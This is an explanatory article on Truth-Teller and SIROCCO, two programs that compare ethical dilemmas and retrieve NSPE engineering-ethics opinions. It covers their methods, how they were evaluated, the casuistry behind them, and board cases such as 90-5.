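# Truth-Teller and SIROCCO: ethical reasoning from expert cases without induced principles

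## What does it mean to reason from cases without inducing principles?

Truth-Teller and SIROCCO are computer programs that approach ethical dilemmas by comparing cases. Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley developed them at the University of Pittsburgh, starting in the mid-1990s. Truth-Teller takes two dilemmas about telling the truth and writes a short text on their similarities and differences. SIROCCO takes an engineer's dilemma and retrieves past opinions on ethics cases, published by the Board of Ethical Review of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). It also suggests numbered provisions of the profession's code of ethics that may be relevant. Neither program learns general rules from its cases or gives a verdict.

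A case here is a described situation that calls for an ethical decision. Truth-Teller's cases are dilemmas with no recorded answer. SIROCCO's cases have been analysed by experts, and each includes the board's conclusion and its reasons.

### Three ways to use past cases

McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, describe Victor, a young lawyer who runs his own business. A client needs a complex legal transaction of a kind Victor has never done. Should he tell the client about his inexperience? A program with a store of other cases could apply them to Victor's problem in three different ways.

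A program could retrieve the cases most like Victor's and compare them with it. One might be the case of Terry, a Little League baseball coach who discovers halfway through the season that the star player is three months over the age limit. The program would report what the two situations have in common and how they differ, and leave the judgment to a person. This is case-based reasoning, the AI method of solving a new problem by retrieving stored past problems and comparing them with it. SIROCCO both retrieves and compares cases, while Truth-Teller only compares a pair that someone gives it.

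Alternatively, the program could learn a general rule from cases that already have answers, then apply the rule to Victor without going back to the cases. This is called principle induction. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson describe a plan for it on their website, Machine Ethics. They start from cases on which people generally agree, work out the relevant features and duties, form a principle that balances the duties when they conflict, and build that principle into a machine.

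Or the program could learn to score answers from people's choices. People see several possible answers to a question and mark the ones they prefer. Training on those choices produces a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In Victor's case, it would give one score to "tell the client" and another to "keep quiet". Developers then adjust a language model towards answers that score well. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning with human feedback as aligning a model's behaviour with the stated preferences of a group of users.

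A sceptical client could read the cases behind a comparison, or the rule produced by induction, but a reward model's score comes with no cases or rule to read.

### Why not deduce the answer?

McLaren and Ashley regarded ethics, like law, as a "weak analytic" domain, where people have to justify their decisions with arguments or explanations but cannot derive the correct answer by deduction or formal proof. In geometry, by contrast, someone who accepts the axioms and can follow the proof has to accept the theorem.

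Victor's case shows the limits of deduction. Truth-Teller's description of the case includes the principle that a professional on whom someone depends should disclose inexperience. The principle doesn't determine whether a lawyer who has handled simpler transactions of a similar sort counts as inexperienced, or how heavily this client depends on him. Victor also has reasons to stay silent, since the work would bring him money and professional standing, and the principle gives no way to weigh those reasons against the client's claim to know.

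McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argues that it is difficult, if not impossible, to define a principle so that anyone could apply it deductively. This is because principles are abstract and "open-textured", meaning that no definition settles in advance exactly which cases they cover, whereas the facts of a case are concrete.

Adopting an ethical theory would not obviously close the gap. McLaren's survey of the field, reprinted as *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), covers Aristotle's virtue theory, Kant's ethics of respect for persons, the utilitarianism of Bentham and Mill, and W. D. Ross's list of duties. There is no universal agreement on which is best, and all of them are hard to program without simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation. The difficulty of programming them is the more serious problem, because a designer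 could choose a theory despite the disagreement but would still have to apply its abstract terms to one lawyer, one client and one unfamiliar transaction.

This explains why McLaren and Ashley looked for a method that gives reasons rather than proofs, but it doesn't prove that comparing cases works any better.

### Casuistry and Strong's five steps

They found one in medical ethics. Casuistry is the practice of resolving a moral problem by comparing it with clearer or already settled cases. Feng and colleagues trace the name to theologians and lawyers of the 14th to 17th centuries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003), the Catholic casuists among them examined an action by asking a fixed set of questions: who did it, to whom, where, when, why, how and by what means.

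*AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* recounts how the practice later fell into disrepute and how the mathematician Blaise Pascal accused the casuists of drifting from the clarity of Christian belief as their cases grew more detailed. Casuistry's modern revival owes most to *The Abuse of Casuistry*, which the ethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1988. That year Carson Strong, a medical ethicist, published a chapter on justification in ethics that reduced the method to a procedure.

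The revived casuistry starts from the claim that people often agree about particular cases even though they disagree endlessly about moral theories. Their surest judgements are about paradigm cases, whose right answers are clear enough that other cases can be compared with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* gives the Tuskegee syphilis study as a paradigm of wrongdoing in medical research. A casuist collects the facts of a new case, compares it with one or more paradigms, and becomes less confident the more it differs from them.

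A person's judgment about a new case depends largely on which paradigm they compare it to. A surrogate-motherhood contract has real similarities to both hiring a babysitter and paying a prostitute, and the two comparisons support different judgments about it.

Toulmin also had a practical argument. He recalled that the members of a national commission on research ethics he had worked with often agreed on contentious matters, such as research on prisoners and children, although they would never have agreed on the deepest theoretical or religious reasons for their positions. This is one advocate's recollection of one commission, so it is weak evidence for the method in general, but it is encouraging for someone who wants to build a program before philosophers have settled on a theory.

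Strong's procedure has five steps. In McLaren and Ashley's restatement, a person facing a moral problem should do the following:

1. Identify the duties that come with people's roles in the situation, and the middle-level principles that bear on it. (A middle-level principle is narrower than a whole ethical theory and broader than a single case, such as "respect a patient's choices".)
2. Identify the courses of action available.
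3. Identify the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type can differ from one another. These are the factors, and looking at other cases of the same type helps to find them.
4. For each option, find a paradigm case, real or hypothetical, in which that option would be justifiable, and identify the middle-level principle that would justify it.
5. Compare the case at hand with the paradigms and determine which one it is closest to, going by the factors present.

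For Victor, the relevant principles and duties would include the client's claim to be informed and a lawyer's duty to the client. His options are to speak or stay silent. The factors might be how difficult the transaction is and how much the client could lose if it goes wrong. A paradigm for speaking could be a surgeon about to perform a dangerous operation for the first time, and one for silence could be a lawyer filling in a routine lease from a standard form, also for the first time. Victor's transaction is complex, which puts him nearer the surgeon. How much nearer is a matter of judgement, since the fifth step includes no formula for closeness.

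Truth-Teller supplies the comparison that the fifth step needs, but McLaren and Ashley state explicitly that it does not implement the whole procedure. People do much of the preparatory work by encoding each dilemma's participants, possible actions and reasons for each action. The program does not search for paradigms, and it can be given Terry's dilemma to compare with Victor's even though Terry's is no more settled. It also does not determine which option the comparison favours. Strong himself took part in the program's evaluation.

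### Case-based reasoning and its legal ancestor

The computing side of the work came from law. Anglo-American courts follow *stare decisis*, the standard that judges should decide similar cases similarly. The standard does not define similarity, and what counts as similar can depend on which side a lawyer represents. According to *Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2005), research on this problem in the early 1980s laid the foundation for "interpretive" case-based reasoning, in which a program interprets a new case in light of earlier interpretations.

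The landmark program was HYPO, which Ashley completed in his doctoral research after starting the project with Edwina Rissland at the University of Massachusetts. HYPO analysed a new trade-secret dispute, retrieved relevant precedents, sorted them by how closely they matched, and chose the best ones for each party. It then generated an argument in three moves (a point, a counterpoint and a rebuttal) and used hypothetical variations to probe the strengths and weaknesses of each side. It compared cases along "dimensions", each of which captured a way in which a change in the facts strengthens or weakens a claim. One dimension was the number of times the plaintiff had disclosed the supposed secret. The claim was strongest if the plaintiff had told nobody and, other things being equal, weakened as the number of disclosures rose. HYPO could therefore work out which party a difference between two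 cases helped.

Truth-Teller kept the practice of arguing both sides. Given the cases of Victor and Terry, it produces one argument that Victor has the stronger basis for telling the truth and another that Terry does. But the method comes from law, where courts must respect precedent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why more can usefully be said about choosing between competing analogies in law than in morality at large. No one with authority has ruled on the case of Terry's star player, for example. Engineering ethics lies somewhere in between, because a professional board has published its conclusions.

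McLaren and Ashley also wanted a single method for handling principles, reasons and cases together, which to their knowledge no earlier program had provided. They argued that people find it hard to combine knowledge at such different levels of abstraction. They proposed comparing cases to help decide whether a principle or a reason applies more strongly in one situation than in another.

### What "without induced principles" means

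Both programs, then, contain principles. "Without induced principles" means that people supply them, rather than a program deriving them from the cases.

In Truth-Teller, a reason is a stored rationale for telling the truth, not telling it, or taking some other action, and it may be linked to a principle. Victor's reason to disclose his inexperience is linked to one, but his reason to win the client's goodwill for his own future benefit is not, so the program classes the latter as unprincipled. The case description that the program receives already contains these links.

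In SIROCCO the principles are the code provisions, which the profession wrote and the board cited when it explained its conclusions. McLaren calls this linking of an abstract principle to particular facts "operationalization", and argues that together these links define a principle extensionally, by the set of cases to which experts have applied it. SIROCCO uses the links to predict which provisions and past cases may be relevant to a new problem, but it does not generate new provisions.

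When a system induces principles, adding a decided case can change a rule, and with it the answer to every later dilemma the rule covers. Adding a case to Truth-Teller or SIROCCO provides one more case to compare or retrieve, perhaps with new links to existing principles, but doesn't change the wording of those principles.

The programs do not rely on cases alone. Truth-Teller also uses general rules for strengthening and weakening reasons. For example, a reason counts for more when it arises in a relationship of high trust, such as that between a lawyer and a client. This rule is a generalisation about what matters morally, and the program did not discover it.

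Casuists disagree about the role of principles. Toulmin sees them mainly as reminders of what mattered in past decisions, with no power to justify a new one. Jonsen gives them a larger role and defines a paradigm case as one in which a principle applies most clearly and powerfully. Strong's procedure, which calls for principles in its first and fourth steps, is closer to Jonsen's view, as are Truth-Teller and SIROCCO.

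### From 1994 to 2006

In 1994, Ashley and McLaren presented their scheme for representing ethical cases at a European workshop in Chantilly, France. Two papers on Truth-Teller followed in 1995, one of which reported a test in which five professional ethicists graded the program's comparisons. McLaren and Ashley (1999), in *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO*, introduced SIROCCO as part of an investigation into how people operationalise abstract principles, and McLaren completed a doctoral dissertation on the same subject that year. McLaren's 2003 article reported SIROCCO's main tests, which compared it with a full-text retrieval program and used an ablation, removing one part of the system to measure what that part contributed. McLaren (2006), in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, discussed both programs for readers interested in whether machines could support,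 or even replace, people in ethical reasoning.

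## How does Truth-Teller compare two dilemmas, and how well did it do?

Before Truth-Teller can compare Victor's dilemma with Terry's, a person has to turn both stories into symbols, which a machine can read more easily than ordinary language (*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, 2020). Everything the program reports about them therefore depends on what that person chose to include. McLaren and Ashley (1995) don't say where the dilemmas came from or who encoded them, but they do say they arrived at the format through repeated development and testing.

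### What a person has to encode

The encoder first identifies each person's role in the dilemma. The truth teller is the person who has to decide whether to speak, the truth receiver is the person who would hear the truth, and anyone else with something at stake is an "affected other". In the baseball case, Terry is the truth teller and the league authority is the truth receiver. The affected others are Sammie (the over-age star player), Sammie's teammates and the players on other teams.

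The encoder then picks the relationships between these people from a taxonomy of about 80. The taxonomy covers family, commercial and acquaintance relationships, as well as more abstract ones such as high trust, minimal trust and authority. Victor, for example, is his client's attorney.

The encoder also lists what the truth teller could do. The options always include telling the truth and some version of not telling it, which may be a lie or just silence. Victor and Terry both choose between speaking and silence, but some dilemmas offer a further option. McLaren and Ashley give the example of Rick, whose father is having an affair that Rick's mother doesn't know about. Rick could tell his mother or keep quiet, but he could also talk to his father first.

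Finally, the encoder attaches reasons to each action and records who would benefit. Victor's case has six reasons and Terry's has four:

| Truth teller | Reason | Action it supports | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor | Give a consumer the information needed for a decision | Tell | Client |
| Victor | Disclose professional inexperience | Tell | Client |
| Victor | Avoid an unknown future harm | Tell | Client |
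| Victor | Win goodwill for future benefit | Tell | Victor |
| Victor | Make money | Stay silent | Victor |
| Victor | Gain professional status | Stay silent | Victor |
| Terry | Set children an example of honesty | Tell | Sammie, teammates, other teams' players |
| Terry | Uphold the rules of the game | Tell | Other teams' players |
| Terry | Keep a competitive advantage | Stay silent | Terry, Sammie, teammates |
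| Terry | Spare Sammie emotional distress | Stay silent | Sammie |

Victor's fee is a reason to withhold information from a client, but nobody would offer it as a moral justification. McLaren and Ashley included such reasons because they wanted the program to distinguish selfish reasons from selfless ones and unprincipled reasons from principled ones. McLaren later described the program's comparisons as both ethical and pragmatic.

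Every reason belongs to a hierarchy that McLaren and Ashley adapted from the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying*. The top level has four general reasons for telling the truth or withholding it: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. Every other reason falls under one of these four. For example, a client's right to hear about a lawyer's inexperience and upholding the rules of a game both fall under fairness. Each reason also has three attributes: how critical its consequences are, whether it is altruistic, and whether a principle supports it.

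### Finding the matches

In the first of its four phases, alignment, Truth-Teller looks for reasons, relationships and actions in one case that have counterparts in the other. Two reasons can match exactly, when they are the same, or abstractly, when they fall under the same more general reason.

Victor and Terry share no reasons, but some of their reasons on each side of the choice match at a more abstract level. Among the reasons for speaking, Victor's two about disclosure match Terry's reason to uphold the rules, because all three come under fairness. Among the reasons for silence, Victor's money and status match Terry's competitive advantage, because they all come under producing benefit. The program also pairs the action "tell the truth" in the two cases.

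Terry wants to set an example for children, and nothing in Victor's case matches this. The program labels it a "reason distinction", meaning a reason that applies in only one of the two cases.

An abstract match can be very loose. A client's right to know who is handling a legal transaction has little in common with an age limit in children's baseball, apart from the word "fairness". Because the hierarchy has only four general reasons at the top, two dilemmas that differ in almost every respect can easily have reasons that fall under the same one.

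### Tagging the reasons

In the second phase, qualification, the program adds tags that mark a reason as more or less important. It first considers each reason within its own case. Victor's reason to disclose his inexperience gets these tags:

- high trust and high duty, because the relationship is between a professional adviser and a client;
- principled, because the encoder linked the reason to a principle about professionals on whom others depend;
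- average criticality, because the story mentions no critical consequences;
- altruistic, because the client benefits and Victor does not.

Terry's reason to uphold the rules gets the same tags, except that trust and duty are only average, because a coach does not normally owe players on other teams what a lawyer owes a client.

A short story can leave out details that matter for the criticality tag. A mistake in a complex transaction might lose the client a house or just cause an afternoon of extra paperwork. Victor's story doesn't include this information, so the program assigns average criticality, whereas a human adviser would probably ask Victor what could go wrong.

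The program then compares the aligned items across the two cases and tags the differences. It marks the fairness match as stronger for Victor because his case involves higher trust and duty. It marks the example to children as a reason only Terry has. It marks telling the truth as "fully principled" only in Terry's case, because principles support both of Terry's reasons for speaking, but no principle supports Victor's wish for goodwill.

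### When is one reason stronger than another?

To decide that Victor's fairness reason is the stronger one, the program needs a definition of "stronger". McLaren and Ashley print it in a footnote. Reason X is stronger than reason Y if, and only if, at least one of these conditions holds:

1. X has higher criticality than Y.
2. X is stronger than Y on at least one qualifier, and weaker on none. The footnote lists the qualifiers as trust, duty, altruism and being principled.

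The definition needs no numerical weights. If two reasons are equally critical, but one arises in a relationship of greater trust and the other is more altruistic, neither counts as stronger, so the program never has to weigh trust against altruism. But a more critical reason counts as stronger even if it does worse on all four qualifiers.

The definition gives a sensible result for Victor and Terry. But can two reasons each be stronger than the other? To test this, take an invented third case, in which someone selling a used car knows that the brakes are failing. The seller's reason to tell the buyer is highly critical, since the buyer could die, but the relationship involves only average trust and duty. The tags would look like this:

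| Reason to tell the truth | Criticality | Trust | Duty | Altruistic | Principled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victor: disclose inexperience | Average | High | High | Yes | Yes |
| Terry: uphold the rules | Average | Average | Average | Yes | Yes |
| Car seller (invented): disclose failing brakes | High | Average | Average | Yes | Yes |

Victor's reason is stronger than Terry's by the second condition, and Terry's is not stronger than Victor's by either, so that comparison is consistent. But the car seller's reason is stronger than Victor's by the first condition, because failing brakes are more critical, and Victor's is stronger than the seller's by the second, because it has higher trust and duty and is no lower on altruism or principle. As printed, the definition therefore allows each of two reasons to be stronger than the other, which contradicts the ordinary meaning of "stronger".

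Restricting the second condition to reasons of equal criticality would make the seller's reason stronger than Victor's and remove the contradiction. The program may have worked this way, because elsewhere in the paper McLaren and Ashley list high criticality among the attributes it applies as qualifiers. If criticality also counts as a qualifier in the second condition, Victor's reason is weaker on one qualifier and fails that condition.

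The contradiction may also have been rare in practice, because the program handles some pairs with very different stakes separately, before comparing the strength of the reasons in each dilemma.

### Choosing what to emphasise

By this stage the program has more material than a short text can use. In the third phase, marshaling, it selects the similarities and differences to emphasise. It begins by assigning the pair of dilemmas to one of five "comparison contexts":

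- **Comparable dilemmas, similar reasons:** the cases have similar reasons both for telling the truth and for not telling it.
- **Comparable dilemmas, similar criticality:** the cases resemble each other because the possible consequences of both are critical.
- **Comparable reasons:** the cases have similar reasons for telling the truth or for not telling it, but not for both.
- **Incomparable dilemmas, different reasons:** the cases have no similar reasons for the same action.
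- **Incomparable dilemmas, different criticality:** the possible consequences differ too much in how critical they are.

Victor and Terry belong to the first context because they have an abstract match for speaking (fairness) and another for silence (producing benefit). Here the program starts with what the cases share, then gathers material to argue that each person has the better case for telling the truth.

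The fairness match is both a similarity and a difference, because fairness gives both people a reason to speak but gives Victor a stronger one. The program's most lawyerly feature is that it can identify a reason two cases share and then distinguish the cases by how strong that reason is in each.

### Turning the selection into sentences

The fourth phase, interpretation, produces prose for readers with no technical background. The program uses an augmented transition network, a kind of graph that determines which types of statement can follow one another. Each comparison context has its own part of the graph. As the program moves through that part, it generates basic units of discourse, each of which becomes roughly one sentence.

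The text on Victor and Terry first describes their dilemmas as similar and lists the reasons they share. It then gives one argument for Victor, which is that the shared reason of fairness is stronger in his case because there is more trust and duty between him and his client. That sentence comes directly from the tag on the fairness match.

For Terry there are four arguments:

1. Speaking up would set the children an example of honesty. This comes from the reason distinction that the program found during alignment.
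2. Terry's reason for silence is weaker than Victor's, because the competitive advantage is probably small.
3. Terry's reasons for telling the truth are all principled, while Victor's are not. This comes from the "fully principled" tag.
4. Terry's reasons for telling the truth appear purely altruistic, while Victor has a selfish one.

The text stops there, without a verdict.

The third and fourth arguments both depend on a single item in Victor's encoding, the wish to win goodwill, which counts against him once as unprincipled and again as selfish. A simple count of the arguments favors Terry, but it includes this item twice. It is also odd that the item counts against Victor at all, since he has duties to the client as well, and those are no weaker because honesty might also be good for business. The two arguments make sense as criticism of the purity of Victor's motives but are much weaker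 as arguments about whether he ought to speak.

Terry's reasons might also seem purely altruistic only because of how the case was encoded. A coach who keeps quiet about an over-age player risks being found out, which gives the coach a selfish reason to confess. Nobody entered that reason, and if someone had, the program could no longer have described Terry's reasons as purely altruistic.

The text omits two reasons that the encoder entered, and including them would have given Victor's side of the argument three points instead of one. One is protecting Victor's client from an unknown future harm, which supports speaking and has no counterpart in Terry's case. The other is the distress that disclosure would cause Sammie, which gives Terry a reason for silence unlike any of Victor's. McLaren and Ashley don't explain why the text omits these reasons.

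### Victor and Josh

The program produces a very different text when it compares Victor with Josh. Josh meets a man whom he recognises from the newspaper as a murderer on the run. The man has killed two of his three ex-wives, and the third, Judy, is Josh's neighbour. He asks Josh where Judy lives.

Truth-Teller assigns this pair to the context of incomparable dilemmas with different criticality. The text first states that Josh's decision is a matter of life and death, which makes the two dilemmas difficult to compare. It then gives Josh's reasons for not telling the truth, which are the danger to Judy's life and the distress her murder would cause her family. It describes Victor's reasons as far less critical and lists all six, four for speaking and two for silence. It does not discuss which man has the better case for telling the truth.

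Here the program lists the reason about unknown future harm that it left out of the comparison with Terry. The encoding of Victor's case evidently contained this reason all along, so the omission came from how the program selects its material.

The example also shows that the five contexts overlap. The text gives Victor and Josh no shared reason for the same action. Josh's reasons for withholding the truth concern harm, whereas Victor's concern benefit to himself, and the text gives no reason for Josh to tell the truth. The pair would therefore also fit the context of incomparable dilemmas with different reasons. The program instead opened with the stakes, as a person surely would.

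Calling the dilemmas hard to compare is more debatable. Most people would readily agree that Josh may mislead the murderer, though Immanuel Kant, who discussed a similar example in 1797, famously disagreed. This makes Josh's case a good candidate for a paradigm case. A casuist following Strong's procedure could reason that a threat to someone's life justifies withholding the truth from Josh's questioner, and that Victor needs some other justification for silence because there is no such threat in his office. The difference in stakes makes this comparison informative. Truth-Teller's text points out the difference but leaves readers to infer what it means for Victor.

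### What the ethicists thought

McLaren and Ashley tested the program with five ethicists: Reidar Lie, James Nelson, Carson Strong, Matt Keefer and Ross Parham. They called the test a formative evaluation, meaning one that guides further development. They wanted to know whether the program's comparisons were at least within the range of human ones, and what needed improvement.

In the first of two experiments, each ethicist read 22 comparisons. Truth-Teller generated 20 of them, about pairs of cases that McLaren and Ashley selected at random. A graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor wrote the other two. The ethicists knew that some texts came from people and some from a program, but not which texts or how many.

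McLaren and Ashley asked them to grade the texts as they would grade short answers by undergraduates, and to ignore clumsy wording unless it seriously damaged the substance. Each text received three grades from 1 to 10:

- **Reasonableness**, from wrong-headed to sophisticated.
- **Completeness**, from shallow and inadequate to comprehensive and deep.
- **Context sensitivity**, from very insensitive to perceptive.

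The second experiment focused on context sensitivity. The ethicists read five more of the program's texts, each comparing Victor's case with a different dilemma. The texts on Terry and Josh were among them. This time each ethicist graded the five texts as a set, giving one grade on each scale.

| Mean grade | Reasonableness | Completeness | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 program texts, random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
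| 2 human texts | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Better human text alone | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Weaker human text alone | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 5 program texts about Victor, as a set | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

(The paper does not print the grades for the weaker human text, but they follow from the other human grades.)

On average, the program scored between 1.5 and 1.9 points below the two people. One human text had the highest mean of all 22 on every scale. The other scored much closer to the program's level, and only two of the program's 20 texts beat it on all three scales. McLaren and Ashley found it encouraging that some of the program's grades were higher than those of a text by someone with postgraduate training. The comparison is lenient, though, because it sets the best of 20 program texts against a single human one.

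McLaren and Ashley concluded that the program was "somewhat successful" and that its comparisons were mostly reasonable, though not as good as people's. The grades support that modest conclusion but not a precise estimate of the gap, for two reasons that McLaren and Ashley acknowledged. There were too few human texts, only two, and the people and the program wrote about different pairs of cases, so a human text may have scored well because its pair was easy to compare. McLaren and Ashley thought it premature to run a stricter test, using the same pairs for both, while the program was still under development.

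Another reason for caution is that two of the five graders had connections to the project. Strong had devised the procedure that helped to inspire it, and Keefer was apparently the Matthew Keefer who wrote *Ethical Reasoning Strategies and Their Relation to Case-Based Instruction* (1996) with Ashley at the University of Pittsburgh a year later. The paper gives the highest, lowest and mean grade for each text but not each grader's grades, so readers can't check whether these two were more generous than the rest. The ethicists may also have guessed which texts were the program's, because its output repeatedly says that somebody "has the reason to" do something. They were told to ignore awkward phrasing, but they could still have recognized the program by it.

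The experiment also had no simpler program as a baseline. A program that only listed the reasons in each case, without tags or comparison contexts, might have scored 3 or 6, so it is unclear how much the qualification and marshaling phases added. The completeness grades are also ambiguous, because either the program or the person who encoded the case may have left out a missing consideration.

### Did the program adapt to context?

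Truth-Teller received its lowest grade for context sensitivity in the first experiment and its highest in the second. McLaren and Ashley believe the second format made this ability easier to see. A reader can't tell from the comparison of Victor with Terry alone whether the program would write the same way about any two cases. The comparison with Josh shows that it wouldn't, because there the program drops the two-sided argument and opens with the danger to Judy's life.

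That is a plausible explanation for the rise in context sensitivity from 6.1 to 7.0. It is less convincing for the rise in completeness from 6.2 to 6.9, since reading four other texts does not make a text more thorough. The choice of cases could also have contributed. McLaren and Ashley selected the pairs at random for the first experiment but do not report doing so for the second, in which every comparison used a case with six encoded reasons. The second experiment also produced only 15 grades (five graders with three scales each) and included no human set for comparison, so the higher grades are only suggestive.

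### The graders' criticisms

McLaren and Ashley also invited the ethicists to criticise the texts, and several complained that the program treated each story as fixed and never explored hypothetical changes to it. An ethicist discussing Victor's dilemma would soon ask what would follow if Victor could bring in a more experienced colleague, or if the client had already asked him outright whether he had done this before. Changes like these help to show which facts the judgment depends on.

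HYPO, Ashley's earlier legal program, could generate such variations. McLaren and Ashley considered borrowing its approach and modifying the factors in a case, but they pointed out that this would require a more elaborate representation of reasons, actions and people. Truth-Teller encodes Victor's client as little more than a person connected to him by an "attorney of" link, which leaves few details to vary.

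The ethicists also tended to question the abstract matches. One objected when the program connected gaining professional status with making money because both produce benefit. McLaren and Ashley offered two explanations, one of which was that the hierarchy might lack a level in between, such as "gaining selfish job benefits", that would describe what the two reasons share far better than "producing benefit" does. In that case, a more detailed hierarchy would solve the problem.

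Their other explanation was that people who reflect on ethical dilemmas usually look for exact matches between reasons or principles. If so, extra levels would not be enough, because the graders would be objecting to abstract matching itself. The comparison of Victor with Terry depends entirely on abstract matching because the two cases have no identical reasons. Without it, the program would have had to class them as incomparable. McLaren and Ashley left open when, if ever, an abstract match is interesting or important.

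## What do an engineering ethics board's opinions add to its code?

Truth-Teller matched Victor's dilemma with Terry's under the heading of fairness, but it had no record of what fairness had required in practice. For SIROCCO, McLaren and Ashley turned to engineering, a profession that had been publishing such records for decades.

### The board and its opinions

According to NSPE's *New Ethics Case Studies Published* (2021), the society set up its Board of Ethical Review in June 1954 because engineers, state societies and local chapters kept asking how the code of ethics applied to specific circumstances. The board published its first case in 1958, about questionable conduct on a hydroelectric project financed by the World Bank. NSPE counted more than 600 cases in *Easy Access to Everything Ethics* (2020) and now counts more than 650. The cases, whose numbers begin with the year, range from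 bold type in a telephone directory (Case 72-1) to the use of artificial intelligence in engineering (Case 24-2), which Rauch and Weber (2026) use as their worked example in *ProEthica*.

The code takes up only two pages of NSPE's (2021) ethics guide. It opens with six broad canons, one of which is to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Two longer parts follow, with numbered rules of practice and professional obligations. Section II.1.c, for example, is clause c of the first rule of practice.

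An opinion begins with the facts, using labels such as "Engineer A" instead of names. It then gives one or more questions, the relevant code provisions, a discussion and a conclusion. McLaren and Ashley were most interested in the discussion, where the board explains which facts make a provision apply and how its earlier opinions bear on the new case.

### An unsafe building and a lawyer's instruction

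Two provisions of the code conflict in Case 90-5, which appears in full in NSPE's *Failure To Report Information Affecting Public Safety*. The tenants of an apartment building sue the owner to make him repair defects that affect the quality of their homes. The owner's attorney hires Engineer A to inspect the building and testify for the owner. Engineer A finds serious structural defects that the tenants' lawsuit does not mention, and believes they are an immediate threat to the tenants' safety. The attorney says the findings must stay confidential because they are part of a lawsuit, and Engineer A complies. Was it ethical for Engineer A to keep the findings confidential?

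In 1990, Section II.1.a made protecting the public's safety, health, property and welfare an engineer's primary obligation. If someone overruled an engineer's professional judgment and this endangered the public, the engineer had to tell the client or employer and any other appropriate authority. Section II.1.c barred engineers from revealing information they had obtained in a professional capacity without the client's or employer's consent, unless the law or the code authorised or required it.

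The board had an earlier opinion on each duty. In Case 84-5, an engineer recommended that the client hire a full-time representative for a construction site, because carrying out the design could be dangerous. The client found this too expensive, and the engineer went ahead without one. The board found a violation of Section II.1.a, since the engineer had apparently put the client's costs ahead of public safety.

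In Case 82-2, an engineer inspected a house for its prospective buyers, found it in generally good condition with a few minor faults, and sent a copy of the report to the real estate firm handling the sale. The buyers objected that this weakened their bargaining position. The board saw no sign that the engineer had meant to harm them but still found the disclosure unethical, because the clients had a right to confidentiality.

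In Case 90-5 the board accepted that Engineer A "technically" owed confidentiality to the client, an attorney, but gave two reasons why disclosure was still right. It argued that, unlike in Case 82-2, there was no conflict of interest over the information, because the attorney was acting for the owner. It also cited the exception in Section II.1.c for disclosures that the code authorises. The board held that when public safety is in danger, engineers have a responsibility to disclose as well as a right. It concluded that Engineer A had acted unethically by not reporting the defects directly to the tenants and the public authorities.

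The argument about conflicts of interest is weak. The disclosure in Case 82-2 did harm because the information went to the other side in a negotiation. In Case 90-5 the other side is the tenants, who are suing the owner and could use the engineer's findings against him, so it hardly matters that the owner and his attorney agree. A much better reason for treating the cases differently is that the apartment building might collapse on its tenants, while the house in Case 82-2 had a few minor faults that threatened nobody. The board could have based its conclusion on the danger alone.

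A sceptic might reply that the board only applied a ranking the code already contained. Section II.1.a called the duty to the public primary, and the study guide that NSPE prints with the code still ranks the public first, the employer or client second and other stakeholders third. But that ranking leaves open several things Engineer A needed to know:

- Under Section II.1.a an engineer might have to notify an "authority". Tenants are not an authority, but the board wanted Engineer A to tell them directly.
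- The duty to notify applied when someone overruled an engineer's judgment. The attorney never disputed the findings and only asked for silence, yet the board found a duty to report all the same.
- Engineer A had already told the attorney about the danger. The board did not think that was enough.
- The attorney had presented silence as a legal obligation. The board did not discuss whether this was correct, and did not accept it as an excuse.

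A conscientious engineer with only the code to read could have gone wrong on any of these points.

### Defining a principle through its cases

McLaren argues that such links define a principle extensionally, whereas an intensional definition states general conditions that anyone can apply by deduction. For example, a whole number is even if dividing it by two leaves no remainder. An intensional definition of Section II.1.a would have to specify how serious a danger must be, how certain the engineer must be of it, and who counts as an appropriate authority, for all kinds of engineering work.

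An extensional definition of the same clause would instead list cases in which the board has applied it, such as the construction site with no full-time representative and the apartment building whose defects a lawyer wanted kept secret. McLaren and Ashley (2000), in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, reached this idea after studying hundreds of professional ethics opinions. They hypothesized that the explanations in such opinions had gradually defined the principles.

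The board has described one such change itself. Section II.4 requires engineers to act for each employer or client as "faithful agents or trustees". In an opinion on NSPE's website, the board recalls applying this language to employed engineers who had to keep their employers' confidences, as in Case 61-8, and more recently also to what engineers in private practice owe their clients and the public. A reader would not have expected this from the wording alone, which mentions employers and clients but not the public.

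The word "extensional" is slightly too strong for what the opinions provide. In logic, a term's extension is everything the term applies to, including things nobody has come across yet, but the board's opinions cover only a sample of the situations that fall under Section II.1.a. Suppose an engineer thinks that a balcony will probably become unsafe within ten years, and the owner wants this kept secret. The situation resembles Case 90-5 because residents are at risk and don't know it, and Case 82-2 because nobody is in immediate danger. The opinions don't settle which case the engineer should follow.

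McLaren's hypothesis concerns only which provisions and past cases might be relevant to a new problem. Predicting that is much easier than predicting the right answer.

### How the board ties provisions to facts

The board operationalises its principles in several ways. The simplest is to apply a provision to specific facts. In Case 84-5 it tied Section II.1.a to a sequence of events: the engineer recommended a site representative, the client refused to pay for one, and the engineer carried on with the work. The finding depends on the whole sequence. If the engineer had withdrawn after the client refused, the danger would have been the same, but the engineer would presumably not have violated the code.

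The board can also let one provision override another. Section II.1.a prevailed over Section II.1.c in Case 90-5, but only because people were in danger. A record of the override that left out the danger would allow engineers to break confidences in general, which would contradict Case 82-2.

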